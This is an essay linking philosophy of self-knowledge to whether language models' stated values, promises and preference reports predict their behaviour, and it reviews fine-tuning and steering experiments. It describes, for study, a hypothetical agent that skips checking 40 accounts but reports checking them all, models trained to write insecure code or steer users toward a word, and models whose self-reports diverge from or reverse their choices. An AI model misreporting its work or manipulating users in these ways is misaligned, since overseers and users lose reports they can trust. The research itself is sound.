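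He therefore replaces "best" with "desirable", meaning that the option has attractive qualities, such as being pleasant. This handles both dinners but loses the guarantee that came with the rule for belief. Byrne describes lying miserably on the sofa, knowing that a bike ride in the sunshine would be desirable and not wanting to go. He doesn't mistakenly report a desire to cycle, because he can tell that he intends to stay where he is, even though staying has no attractive qualities. Knowing what they intend can stop people from applying the rule where it would fail. Byrne thinks that in most other cases people want what they judge desirable, so the rule usually gives true answers.

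Roche (2023), in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, offers a reason to expect this. His interest in personal identity makes him both want to watch the TV series *Severance* and judge that watching it would be desirable. Since many of the same factors shape people's desires and their judgements of desirability, the two will often agree. Roche admits that this isn't conclusive. He also discusses Sinclair, a smoker who has decided that he urgently needs to quit but keeps checking his watch before his break. Roche suggests that Sinclair may have an urge for a cigarette rather than a desire for one. That might save the rule, but it wouldn't help anyone predict what Sinclair will do on his break.

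The most troubling cases for language models involve testimony. *Knowing Our Desires* points out that a person can believe flossing is desirable because her dentist told her so, yet have no desire to floss. Whether a value judgement indicates a desire depends on how the person came to make it. A model has learned almost everything it knows about what is good from what people wrote, so it may correctly judge that honesty is good without having any desire to be honest.

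Intentions need yet another rule. Byrne proposes that people move from "I will do this" to "I intend to do this". He rejects the idea that they infer an intention from an option's being the best, because people also form intentions when no option is best, as when they decide whether to pour the vodka or the orange juice first. His own rule has obvious counterexamples. A student who skipped the lectures knows that he will fail the exam but doesn't intend to, and a marathon runner knows that she will wear down her shoes but doesn't intend to. Both are predicting their future from evidence, and Byrne's solution is that people don't infer an intention when they think their belief about what they will do rests on good evidence.

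By this test, "I will recommend A again" is merely a behaviour forecast if the assistant bases it on a log of its past recommendations. But Byrne's rule now requires the speaker to know what her prediction rests on, and people are often wrong about such things. Byrne thinks this is manageable, because a person can identify her evidence by asking what she believes. That seems optimistic for a model. When it says that it will be honest with the next user, it might unknowingly be making a forecast based on thousands of descriptions of AI assistants in its training text, none of which it could list.

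### When the question creates the answer

Evans's method may also produce a new attitude instead of finding an old one. Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, compares it with answering the question "Are your toes wiggling?" by trying to wiggle them and then saying yes. The answer is true by the time it is given, but it doesn't tell the questioner what the toes were doing when he asked. Similarly, a woman with no opinion about whether it is raining may look out of the window, form the belief that it is, and truthfully report that belief.

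It matters a great deal when a value began, even if the timing might seem not to matter for a belief about rain, because the listener usually wants to know about a standing attitude that will govern what the speaker does later. Gertler gives the example of Nick, whose family taught him that spilling salt brings bad luck. He now knows that this is a superstition, but when he spills salt he feels a sense of doom and has to throw a pinch over his shoulder. If someone asks whether he believes that spilling salt brings bad luck, he considers the evidence and firmly says no. A guest who had seen him spill salt at dinner would predict his behaviour better than someone relying on his answer.

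Gertler thinks Nick does believe the superstition, and that he could discover this by imagining the salt falling and noticing his dread. He could then sensibly say "Spilling salt does not bring bad luck, but I believe that it does." Although this looks like Moore's absurdity, Nick is reporting that his settled habits disagree with his present judgement. Some philosophers would deny that such a habit is a belief, but it still explains what he does with the salt.

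Her other example is Lucy, who has long believed that she will marry her partner, Schroeder. When someone asks about their future, she happens to be worried about money. She thinks of Schroeder's poor prospects and says she doubts they will ever marry. Gertler bases this on experiments by Wilson and Kraft, who found that people asked to explain their feelings about a partner tend to cite reasons that are easy to think of and put into words. These may not be the reasons behind the feelings, and citing them can change the feelings. So asking Lucy about the future might fail to reveal her old belief and might also lead her to form a new one in its place.

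Byrne replies that a speaker need not reopen the question. If a friend asks him whether he believes that Obama was born in Hawaii, he can answer by recalling that Obama was born there. This works when there is a stored answer to recall. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people cannot avoid the problem by resolving to draw no new conclusions, because they would first have to know which conclusions they had already drawn.

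A better reply is that a new judgement can show how a person was already disposed to judge. In Gertler's own example, most people have never considered whether there are bicycles on the moon, but if asked they would immediately say no, using what they already know. Gertler objects that a person who limits herself to evidence she already has is looking inward, and so is no longer using Evans's method. This hardly matters to a listener, because the person is still thinking about the moon and doesn't need to see how her mind works.

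A language model may find it easier than a person to meet this restriction. Without a search tool or a camera, it must answer from what training left in its parameters and what is already in its context window. If the conversation contains nothing relevant, its fresh judgement about deception will express a disposition it had before the question.

Nick's case shows the limits of this reply, because he also used only what he already knew and still missed the attitude that controls his hand. Context can also affect a model's judgements more than a worry about money affected Lucy's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that models' beliefs depend far more on context than human beliefs do, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An interview about ethics is one such situation, so a model's judgement there might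 accurately reveal how it is disposed to judge in interviews about ethics, but little about what it will do when processing a refund.

### The bridging condition

Suppose a developer asks the charity assistant whether it values honesty. Using Evans's method, the assistant considers whether it is acceptable to deceive people. It thinks about donors who give money because of a false claim, concludes that deceiving them is wrong, and answers that it values honesty. Richard Moran would add that the assistant is making up its mind by deliberating, rather than observing what it already thinks. On either account, it can answer without examining its own mechanisms.

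The developer now has the assistant's judgement about deception. Whether she has also learned anything about how it will treat donors depends on a further condition, called the bridging condition. When a speaker reports a value by evaluating the thing valued, the report reliably predicts conduct in a given range of situations only if the same evaluation also steers what the speaker does in those situations. This means that if the evaluation had come out differently, both the report and the conduct would have changed to match.

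The condition applies the idea of grounding to Evans's method. The shared state is an evaluation of deception, so the assistant doesn't need a representation of its own mind. The evaluation has to affect what the assistant does, but other considerations can sometimes outweigh it, in which case the report predicts a tendency and not each action.

A report can match behaviour without meeting the condition, as with the assistant that learned separately to choose charities with strong evidence and to say that it values evidence. Roche's explanation of why desires match judgements of desirability also provides less than the condition requires. The same training might shape both what a model says about deception and whether it deceives, without linking the two. However, experiments on fine-tuned models suggest that a decision and a report can share a representation.

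The condition can fail in several ways even if the assistant didn't lie in the interview. Suppose it later works as an agent checking a charity's accounts before a deadline, skips the last 40, and writes that it has checked them all. It may never have considered whether this was deceptive, because it was treating the sentence as the usual way to end such a summary. If someone had asked, it would have condemned the false statement, much as Nick would have condemned throwing the salt. Or it may have judged the statement deceptive without that judgement influencing what it wrote. Its answer in the interview may then have been like the dental patient's, a correct opinion about what is good that never became a motive.

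To find out which of these had happened, a researcher would have to change the evaluation the assistant used in the interview, for example by convincing it that a certain kind of white lie is harmless, and then see whether it starts telling such lies in its work. Asking more questions about honesty would not help, because the assistant could answer all of them from that same evaluation.

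## The gambler who resolves to stop

In *Being and Nothingness*, Jean-Paul Sartre describes a gambler who has sincerely decided to quit but finds, when he comes near the gaming table, that his decision no longer holds him back. Richard Moran made this man a central example in his work on why people can speak for their own intentions with an authority that nobody else has. The example also helps show what an AI assistant would have to be like before its statements about its future actions could have that authority.

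### Two ways to look at a resolution

Suppose the gambler's wife asks whether he will gamble tonight. He could consult his record. If he has broken four such resolutions this year, the latest is just another fact about him, and weak evidence that he will stay at home. Or he could think about his debts, conclude again that he must stop, and tell her that he won't go. Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, calls a question about oneself theoretical when one answers it by discovering an existing state of mind, and deliberative when one answers it by making a decision.

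The gambler gets into trouble when he wants to discover that he will stay away from the table instead of deciding to. He would like his resolution to keep him away without any further effort. But the resolution is good evidence only while he still endorses it. If he turns to that evidence because his reasons for quitting no longer convince him, he is already wavering, and the evidence has become weaker. His wife doesn't have this problem, because she can treat his resolution like any other fact about him and decide how far to rely on it.

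The gambler can't give up either predicting what he will do from his record or deciding what to do. If he tells his wife that he has changed and she should forget how often he has let her down, he is ignoring what he knows about himself. But telling her that she can work out the odds as well as he can is evasive, because even an excellent forecast of his behaviour doesn't tell her what he has decided.

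The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made a similar point about the sentence "I am going to bed at midnight." A friend who replies "You won't, you never keep such resolutions" does not contradict the speaker in the way that "You won't, because I'm going to stop you" does. The speaker is announcing a decision, while the friend is predicting what he will do. Still, the speaker can't comfortably agree that he never keeps such resolutions and then repeat that he is going to bed at midnight. His friend may plan around what he said about the future, and evidence can count against it even though he didn't base it on evidence.

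*A crisis of commitment* (2015), an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, argues that people can rationally commit to something even when they can't predict that they will succeed. Someone who promises to be faithful for life, or decides to quit smoking, rarely has good evidence that she will manage it, and other people's track records are discouraging. According to the essay, her commitment is reasonable if she has good reasons to do what she commits to, even though those reasons are not evidence that she will do it. This seems right about the speaker, but a listener who is about to take out a thirty-year mortgage with her also needs some evidence that she will keep her commitment. Developers are in the listener's position, so even if a model could commit rationally, they would still have to find out whether it keeps its commitments.

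### Authority that comes from making up one's mind

In *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, Gertler defines agentialism as the view that, in the most important cases, people's knowledge of their own attitudes rests on an entitlement they have as rational agents. This entitlement does not reduce to having good evidence or a reliable way of detecting attitudes. Agentialists therefore go beyond the claim that the transparency method works. Byrne accepts that claim too, and explains the method's success by its safety from error.

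Moran supports the view by imagining a woman who knows all her beliefs and feelings immediately and without error. She might know that she feels betrayed by a friend, agree that the friend did nothing wrong, and see no connection between the two. McGeer's *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* retells the example and describes her as a spectator of her own mind, no better placed than a telepath. She cannot settle what she thinks by considering reasons. For Moran, a person who can do this and concludes that she should quit gambling does not then need to find out whether she intends to quit. If he is right, giving a language model perfect mechanistic self-access would improve its process reports without giving it this kind of authority.

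Tyler Burge reaches a similar conclusion from critical reasoning, in which people assess and correct their own beliefs. As Gertler reconstructs his argument, rational thinkers have an obligation to keep their beliefs in line with their evidence. They can't do so without knowing what they believe, and nobody has an obligation to do the impossible, so they must be able to know it. Burge adds that observing their own beliefs would not give them the right kind of knowledge. His example is a juror who knows that he believes the defendant is guilty, realises that the evidence is weak, and finds that he still believes it. The juror then has to look for a way to get rid of the belief. In real critical reasoning, according to Burge, seeing that the evidence is weak would have removed it.

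Matthew Boyle argues that there are two kinds of self-knowledge and that philosophers should not expect one theory to cover both. A patient whose doctor asks whether her pain is dull or sharp attends to the pain and reports what she finds. She isn't doing anything when she has the pain, and no argument could talk her out of it. But she believes that democracy is in decline, or intends to visit a sick friend, for reasons, and Boyle thinks she knows these attitudes through the activity of making up her mind. If so, researchers who test whether a model can detect a state they have put into it, such as Lindsey's injected thoughts, are studying something closer to the pain than to the intention.

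Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, bases authority on responsibility. He points out that "desire" is ambiguous. A desire to smoke can be an urge, meaning a disposition to behave in a certain way, or what he calls a commitment, meaning the view that one ought to smoke. Someone who never acts on a supposed disposition, even when conditions are right, probably doesn't have it. A commitment can survive many failures as long as the person tries to live up to it, which she can't do without knowing about it. Bilgrami also thinks that resenting what someone did makes sense only if she knew the attitudes she was acting on.

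Bilgrami uses this distinction to defend people's authority even when they deceive themselves. A woman might sincerely say that she believes her health is fine, while her friends can see from her behaviour that she is worried about it. Bilgrami says that she does have the belief she reports, along with a contrary one she is unaware of. Her report is then true but less useful, because her friends still can't tell from it whether she will avoid the doctor. Similarly, on the evening he loses the rent, the gambler may still be right that he is committed to quitting.

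McGeer's version is more practical. She thinks people's statements about their own minds deserve trust because people work to make them true. Someone who says she has forgiven her brother will try to be civil to him. If she snaps at him, she will apologise, explain herself, or admit that she hasn't forgiven him after all. Other people expect this of her, and she learns to expect it of herself.

McGeer therefore disagrees with Moran, who holds that once a person has settled by reasoning what she wants, she doesn't need to do anything more to make herself want it. If she has to work on herself with drugs, training or the help of friends, he thinks she is treating her own mind as a foreign object. McGeer replies that believing or wanting something involves many dispositions to think, speak and act, and reaching a conclusion doesn't create them all at once. A novice pilot may know that she should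 trust her instruments over her sense of balance and still need a warning buzzer.

McGeer's main example, from George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*, also involves gambling. The vicar Farebrother loves Mary Garth but has helped a younger man, Fred Vincy, to court her. Mary will marry Fred only if he reforms. When Fred starts gambling again, Farebrother is tempted to say nothing and let Fred ruin his chances. He decides to warn Fred instead, and confesses the temptation to him to help himself keep to that decision: "I could hardly secure myself in it better." McGeer admires Farebrother for treating his own weakness as a fact to plan around.

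She contrasts him with the banker Bulstrode, who never needs such methods. Bulstrode's conduct follows smoothly from his reasoning because he always manages to conclude that God wants whatever he wants. Likewise, an assistant's reasons may fit its recommendations perfectly only because it finds reasons for whatever it was already going to recommend.

### Gertler's empiricist reply

Gertler imagines two jurors who believe that the defendant is guilty and then come to see that the evidence is weak. The deliberative juror immediately stops believing that the defendant is guilty. The detached juror can't, so he repeatedly pictures the defendant asleep in bed at the time of the crime until the belief fades. Gertler thinks agentialists have noticed a real difference between people like these two jurors but have explained it wrongly.

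Gertler compares the detached juror to Sebastian Gallegos, a US Marine corporal who lost an arm in Afghanistan. Before his injury, he could simply salute when an officer came in. While he was learning to use a robotic arm, he had to think about flexing a biceps he no longer had. He had the same reason to salute in both situations, but he could act on it directly only before the injury. Gertler says someone who can do something directly on the basis of certain reasons occupies the "agential position" on doing it, relative to those reasons.

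Gertler's key point is that both jurors may have discovered their belief in the same way, for instance by picturing the defendant and noticing that he seemed guilty. They differ only in what happened next. Critical reasoning is therefore special because reasons directly affect the belief, and Gertler thinks an ordinary causal connection can provide this effect. The deliberative juror can also infer her new attitude from the weakness of the evidence. This inference is reliable because her attitudes follow her evidence, so she needs no further entitlement.

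Agentialists can answer that a causal connection doesn't explain why the juror is responsible for what she believes. Gertler expects this reply, and claims to have refuted only the argument that empiricists can't account for such cases, not agentialism itself. Her account has a practical advantage for someone deciding whether to trust a speaker, because a researcher can test whether changing an assistant's reasons directly changes its recommendation, whereas it is hard to see how anyone could test for an entitlement.

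The reasons themselves may be suspect. In *Agency and self-knowledge*, Gertler describes Roy, whose daughter wants a loan to open a restaurant. Roy deliberates carefully and concludes that the restaurant will probably succeed, but his affection makes him dwell on her cooking and overlook her lack of business experience and the fact that most restaurants close within a year. If asked, he can report his belief correctly by considering the evidence as he sees it. But his hopes shaped how he sees the evidence, so the correct report is not a sign of rational control. McGeer would advise Roy to look at himself as an outsider would, which is the attitude Moran associates with alienation.

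Agentialism also has more trouble with desires than with intentions. Moran applies his account to both, as well as to beliefs, but Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, objects that it works for desires only if people already have some other way of knowing what they desire. The gambler seems to need one, because he has to know that he craves gambling before he can decide what to do about the craving, and he won't learn that by thinking about his debts. His authority over his intention to quit is therefore easier to defend than any authority over his urges.

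### Reports that get worse with reflection

In *Elusive reasons*, Lawlor (2003) uses psychological research to raise a different problem. In experiments by Timothy Wilson and others, some people analyse why they hold an attitude before reporting it, while others just report it. The researchers then compare the reports with people's later behaviour. According to Bortolotti's summary, explaining or justifying an attitude leads people to report attitudes that don't match their earlier ones or their later behaviour. Gertler's Lucy, who talked herself into doubting that she would marry Schroeder, shows how this might happen.

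This is awkward for Moran because these people seem to have done what he asks. They considered their reasons, reached a conclusion and reported it. Lawlor accepts that they authored their attitudes but argues that their reports can still lack authority. On her view, what people say about their own minds has authority partly because it reliably expresses the attitudes that govern their further choices and behaviour.

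An agentialist could reply that people are allowed to change their minds. If Lucy says she doubts that she will marry, and she does doubt it now, her report is correct even if she felt differently last week. But if she has forgotten her doubts by next week, a friend who relied on them will have learned very little. *Authoring choices and constructing the self* suggests that Moran's position and the psychologists' complement each other. One way to combine them is to say that deliberation makes people responsible for an attitude, but their report of it is useful to others only if the attitude later influences what they do. The second claim is close to the bridging condition for values.

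Lawlor's argument depends only on the direction of the effect, though its size would matter to anyone applying the argument. The effect may not occur in language models, but it suggests caution about asking a model to write out its reasons at length before reporting its values. The model could produce a better argument for a value that has less influence on what it does, even though an interviewer might expect a more accurate report. To test this, a researcher could collect immediate and reasoned answers in separate conversations and see which better match the model's choices.

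### What the gambler owes his wife

The gambler's resolution has to depend on the reasons for and against gambling. If he would keep away from the table no matter what he learned about gambling or his own situation, his avoidance would be more like a phobia than a decision. Moran and Burge emphasise this requirement. It also distinguishes good reasons from mere pressure. A donor who asks the charity assistant for B five times in a row has not given it a reason to recommend B.

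The gambler also has to stick to his resolution. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* considers the idea that weakness of will is a failure to persist in one's resolutions, rather than a failure to do what one judges best, as philosophers have traditionally thought. If the gambler persuades himself at the table that one small game would be harmless, and plays, he does what he now judges best, yet he has still given in. He went wrong by responding to reasons, because doing so reopened a question he had settled precisely so that he wouldn't have to consider it there. So a resolution must carry some weight against second thoughts. Some philosophers explain this by saying that resolving to do something gives a person an additional reason to do it.

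These demands conflict. Never reconsidering would make the gambler rigid, but a gambler who reconsiders every evening hasn't resolved anything. There is probably no formula for how much new information should reopen the question. People handle this partly by judging whether a consideration is new or one they already had in mind when they made the resolution. The gambler, for example, already knew about the pleasure of winning when resolving to stop.

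Finally, he has to make his conduct match what he said. Bilgrami and McGeer both allow for lapses, but his wife can expect him to notice a lapse, admit it, and do something to make the next one less likely, such as handing her his bank card. If he apologises every Sunday and gambles again every Friday, he is keeping only the verbal part of a commitment.

### How a language model compares

Suppose the charity assistant tells a donor, "From now on, I will check a charity's accounts before I recommend it." Within the conversation, it may meet all the gambler's obligations to some degree. It can change its plan when the donor gives it a good reason, its promise stays in the context window, and if it forgets to check, it can correct itself when the donor points this out. It matters a lot whether the assistant responds to good reasons and resists mere insistence, but the donor can't tell from one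 polite change of mind whether a good reason or insistence caused it.

A sceptic will object that a promise can't guide an assistant without memory once a new conversation starts. The assistant may well check the accounts next week, but its promise won't be the reason. For such an assistant, this objection is decisive.

If the assistant can save notes, the case is less clear. It might write, "I have resolved to check accounts first," and find this at the start of the next conversation. The sceptic could say that it is now only reading about somebody's resolution, as it might read an instruction. But Sartre's gambler is in a similar position. He remembers his resolution, finds that the memory doesn't bind him, and has to resolve again. An assistant could do the same if the note also recorded its reasons, for example that two charities had turned out to have false accounts. It could then endorse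 the resolution again for those reasons or find that they no longer apply.

The comparison is imperfect because the gambler also has habits, a sense of shame, and a wife who remembers his promise. The assistant may have only the note, which the company that runs it could delete or rewrite overnight. The same model may also be holding thousands of other conversations that the promise doesn't affect. On Chalmers's view that users talk to an entity bound to one thread, the entities in those other conversations don't break the promise, because they never made it.

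Prompts that change the persona raise this problem even within one thread. The company might rewrite the assistant's instructions halfway through, so that it now speaks as a pushy fundraiser and recommends charities whose accounts it hasn't seen. If goals belong to the character, as Marks and colleagues suggest, the promise may have ended with the character who made it. This doesn't show that the first character couldn't make promises. Some people break their promises when they drink, and their friends learn to allow for it because they can roughly tell when it has happened. A model's changes of character may be harder to predict, since Lu and colleagues found that even questions about a model's own processes can move it away from its usual character. Before relying on the intention, a developer would have to establish which prompts it survives.

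Further training is more drastic, because the developer may fine-tune the model after it has made the promise, and the model has no say in whether its plans survive. The sceptic may add that the intention came from training and so was never the model's own. One of Gertler's examples helps with this objection. Nigella wants to cook aubergine parmigiana but hates shopping, so she persuades her brother Nigel that he should cook it, knowing that he will then buy the ingredients. She caused his intention for a reason that has nothing to do with whether he should cook. The intention is still Nigel's, because he has his own reasons for cooking and can defend it. An intention that comes from training could likewise belong to the model if it is now sensitive to the reasons for checking accounts. Even so, a promise made before fine-tuning is weak evidence about the model that comes out of it.

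Developers might also train a model on its own statements, including conversations in which it promised to check accounts. The model could learn to do what it had promised, in which case making the promise would help bring about the action, much as McGeer describes. Or it could learn only to make such promises more often and more convincingly. Training that rewards a match between promises and later actions gives more reason to expect the first result than training on the promises alone. Even then, the developer would be regulating the model's behavior. Farebrother relied on Fred's help too, but he asked for it because he wanted to keep to his intention. An assistant that can use software could do something similar, for instance by setting up the donation form to reject recommendations submitted without accounts.

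The objection from responsibility is more serious. A person who breaks her word can lose friends or feel ashamed, while a model has nothing obvious to lose. Bilgrami ties commitment to actions that people can justifiably resent, and it is unclear whether resenting a language model makes sense. The best answer is that shame and lost friendships matter to a listener mainly because they change what people do next. If recognizing a lapse reliably changed how an assistant later behaved, the listener would have much of what she wants from a commitment, whether or not the assistant deserved blame. At present, an apology from a model without memory can affect only the rest of that conversation.

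The sceptic can also say that the model is just producing the words a conscientious adviser would produce. That may be true, but the listener can still rely on the promise to the extent that the process producing it also influences what the model does later, even if "commitment" is too strong a word for it. The sceptic's case is therefore strong for ordinary chat across separate conversations, but much weaker for an agent working on one long task with access to a record of its own plans.

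No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested directly whether a model's promise affects what it does, though some come close. Lindsey showed that a model's claim to have meant a word can depend on its earlier internal activity, but the intention concerned a single word already on the page. Atkinson and colleagues compared reported preferences with choices, and Blandfort and Pawar compared forecasts with behaviour. The models in these studies did not promise to do anything.

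A model that always checks accounts would keep a promise to check them even if the promise had no influence on it, so recording whether a model keeps its promise is not enough to show that the promise had an effect. A researcher would also need to give the model some reason to skip the check, such as a deadline, and run a second copy that had made no promise under the same conditions. If both copies checked the accounts equally often, the promise would at best have predicted the first copy's behavior without influencing it.

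## Models that describe preferences they were trained on but never told

Researchers fine-tune a model on choices alone and then ask it what it prefers. If it answers correctly, imitation of training text can't explain the answer, because no text described the preference.

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models on choices such as a sure sum or a 50 percent chance of a larger one. The right answer was always the gamble, but no example labelled an option as risky. Afterwards, with no examples in the context window, the models called themselves risk-seeking. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" They also repeated two other experiments by Betley and colleagues. In one, models learned to write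 insecure code and were then asked whether their code was secure. In the other, models learned to manoeuvre a user into saying a word such as "ring" without saying it themselves, and were then asked questions such as "What word do you want the user to say?"

The question about risk is about an attitude, while the question about code is about behaviour, which anyone could answer by reading the code. The word game comes closest to a goal, because the model steers a whole conversation towards an outcome. It was also the hardest for the model to report. After full fine-tuning, 68 to 72 percent of answers about the word showed awareness of the trained behaviour, compared with 82 percent for code and 100 percent for risk.

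A correct one-word answer about risk is still weak evidence, because only two answers are possible and training on gambles might make risk-related words more likely in any reply. Later experiments therefore used preferences that were much harder to guess.

### A taste for loud washing machines

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 shoppers who each buy one kind of product. Macbeth chooses condos, for example, and Thor chooses refrigerators. For each shopper, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the product, such as a condo's ceiling height. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each shopper. The weights never appeared in the training examples.

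Atkinson and colleagues use the same design and give the formula for an option's score:

U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the weight on an attribute, and the fraction shows where the option falls between that attribute's lowest and highest possible values. The shopper picks the option with the higher score.

Suppose Gregor Samsa is buying a washing machine, with three attributes instead of five to keep the sums short. Noise ranges from 40 to 80 decibels and has a weight of +80, so he likes loud machines. Price ranges from 400 to 1,200 dollars and has a weight of −100. Capacity ranges from 5 to 10 kilograms and has a weight of −40. He has two options:

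- Machine A (50 decibels, 600 dollars, 8 kilograms) scores 80 × 0.25 − 100 × 0.25 − 40 × 0.6 = −29.
- Machine B (70 decibels, 800 dollars, 7 kilograms) scores 80 × 0.75 − 100 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.4 = −6.

Gregor chooses B, although most people would prefer A, which is quieter, cheaper and larger. A model that reliably makes choices like this one must have learned his tastes, because common sense would lead it to A.

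The researchers next give the model new pairs of machines and use logistic regression to find the weights that best explain its choices. In separate conversations, they ask it to state the weights. The results for two imaginary models might look like this:

| Attribute | Weight behind the training choices | Weight inferred from either model's choices | Weight the first model reports | Weight the second model reports |
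|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | +80 | +70 | +60 | −50 |
| Price | −100 | −100 | −90 | −80 |
| Capacity | −40 | −30 | −45 | +40 |

Both models choose as Gregor would. The first model's reported weights correlate at 0.99 with the inferred ones, so its report is faithful. The second model describes an ordinary shopper, and its reported weights correlate at only 0.14.

In the real experiment, the correlation between reported and inferred weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the same models' answers to the same questions barely correlated with those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so the fine-tuned models were not just guessing from general knowledge. They also could not have worked out the weights by rereading their choices, because those were in other conversations. Further training on correct reports for half the shoppers raised the correlation for the other half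 to about 0.75.

Plunkett and colleagues also tested preferences they had not trained, by asking the models to choose for 100 new characters. Before any training on reports, the correlations between the preferences the models described and those shown by their choices were 0.46 and 0.40. A model that used common sense both to choose and to describe its preferences would score fairly well even if its descriptions had no connection to its choices, so these correlations are less impressive than they look.

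### When the reports catch up with the choices

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on models with public weights, which let them look inside the network. They trained low-rank adapters, small sets of added parameters that change a model's behaviour while its original parameters stay fixed. They saved copies of the largest model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, during training.

At step 1,000, the model could already choose for Gregor quite well but described his preferences poorly. The weights inferred from its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with those behind the training examples, a measure Atkinson and colleagues call decision performance. Faithfulness, the correlation between reported and inferred weights, was only 0.25. By step 3,000, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model on reports.

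Not every model followed this path. In Google's Gemma-4 31B, either the two measures rose together or faithfulness stayed low. When the saved copies of Qwen3-32B could reason before answering, their reports were comparatively accurate throughout training. That accuracy is harder to interpret, because a model that reasons first could try out choices in its own text and infer the preference from them.

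The accuracy of the reports also depended on model size. Before fine-tuning, all but the smallest Qwen3 model reported their preferences more accurately than chance, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Learning random preferences destroyed this match, and only the 32-billion-parameter model began to recover it. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose about as well as the largest model but ended up with clearly negative faithfulness, meaning they tended to report the reverse of what they chose. A developer who believed these reports would have been worse off than one who ignored them. Atkinson and colleagues don't have a firm explanation. Since the preferences were random, reports unconnected to them should have scored around zero, so the preferences were probably affecting the reports somehow.

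The researchers removed the adapter's contribution layer by layer to find out what had changed between the two copies of Qwen3-32B. The removals affected the later copy five or six layers earlier in the network than the first copy. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can describe a preference only if the preference is available early enough for its existing language machinery to use.

They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences after they trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more faithful. When they trained only later layers, faithfulness was around zero or negative, so the improvement didn't come simply from training fewer parameters. This is probably their most useful result for developers, because it means two assistants could learn similar choices from the same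 data and still differ greatly in how well they describe their preferences.

In their last experiment, they tested for grounding more directly. They trained matching small adapters on top of the early and late copies of Qwen3-32B, using characters new to both copies. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the one on the late copy reported faithfully. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choices and, separately, to reports. The similarity between these two patterns averaged 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, where 1 would mean that both tasks used the parts in the same proportions and 0 that the patterns were unrelated.

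Reports depended most on layer 38 in both the faithful and unfaithful models. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the faithful models, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. The researchers checked these estimates by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share.

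The scores overlap too much to show whether any individual model's reports are grounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives accurate reports by some unrelated route. Every faithful adapter was also attached to the copy with more training, so the extra training might explain the difference in similarity. A comparison of 100 characters within the early copy avoids this confound, but it found a correlation of only about 0.2 between similarity and faithfulness. Together with the layer-training results, this evidence makes it likely that accurate reports in this setting draw partly on the same representations as the choices, though it falls well short of proof.

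### One small change that moves both

Fine-tuning may need to change very little in a model to produce both a preference and a report of it. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk experiment on Gemma 3 12B with an adapter in a single layer. The adapter added almost the same direction to the model's activations whatever the text was, even an account of the Battle of Trafalgar. Training a single such direction, called a steering vector, without any adapter also produced accurate self-reports. The words most promoted by the vector from the safety-trained model included "cautious", "lowering" and terms for reduction in several other languages. Wang and colleagues think the model already had a general representation of caution and that training strengthened it.

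Bozoukov and colleagues used the smallest possible adapter of this kind, also in one layer. With it, every test answer about risk matched the training, as did 85 percent of those about code and 56 to 66 percent of those about the word game. Within one model, the directions for risk and insecure code were unrelated, and adding one did little for reports about the other behavior. The training therefore doesn't seem to switch on a general capacity for self-knowledge.

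A model's choices and its reports about its preferences may not come from the same state. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, explain that training on gambles might make a model choose gambles and, by a separate route, make it call itself a gambler. Betley and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, and Plunkett and colleagues say that they don't know whether their models introspected. A steering vector doesn't show that one state drives both the choice and the report, because strengthening the concept of risk everywhere could make gambles more attractive and the word "risky" more likely at the same time.

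*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's self-reports and behaviour can be changed largely independently. The study used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and did not train any preferences into them. It added directions to the models' activations and measured the effect on personality and risk questionnaires and on two games, in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for a growing reward until a loss ends the round. Directions derived from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and behaviour in none. Directions derived from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had little effect on what the model reported. Combining the two kinds moved reports and behaviour in opposite directions in 69 to 89 percent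 of attempts, depending on the model, so that a model could, for example, report more caution while taking more risks.

These results may be compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. A direction derived from choices in one game kept only 7 percent of its effect in the other, so it may have represented something like "turn over more cards" rather than an appetite for risk. In that case, the model had no general attitude to report. The models were also about the size at which Atkinson and colleagues found negative faithfulness. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training like Betley's can strengthen a connection that is weak in models without such training. If they are right, a developer can't assume that the connection exists for preferences that arose in other ways.

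A model trained directly to follow a preference can't always report it. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of recipes. The share of dishes in which it avoided all five rose from 4 to about 90 percent. But when Agarwal asked the model what it would avoid that a traditional chef would use, it named on average fewer than 0.2 of the five, worse than before training. It did better when asked what it would put in a particular dish. Those answers predicted whether its own recipes would include each ingredient with 87.8 percent accuracy, compared with 77.4 percent for guessing from how often it avoided each one.

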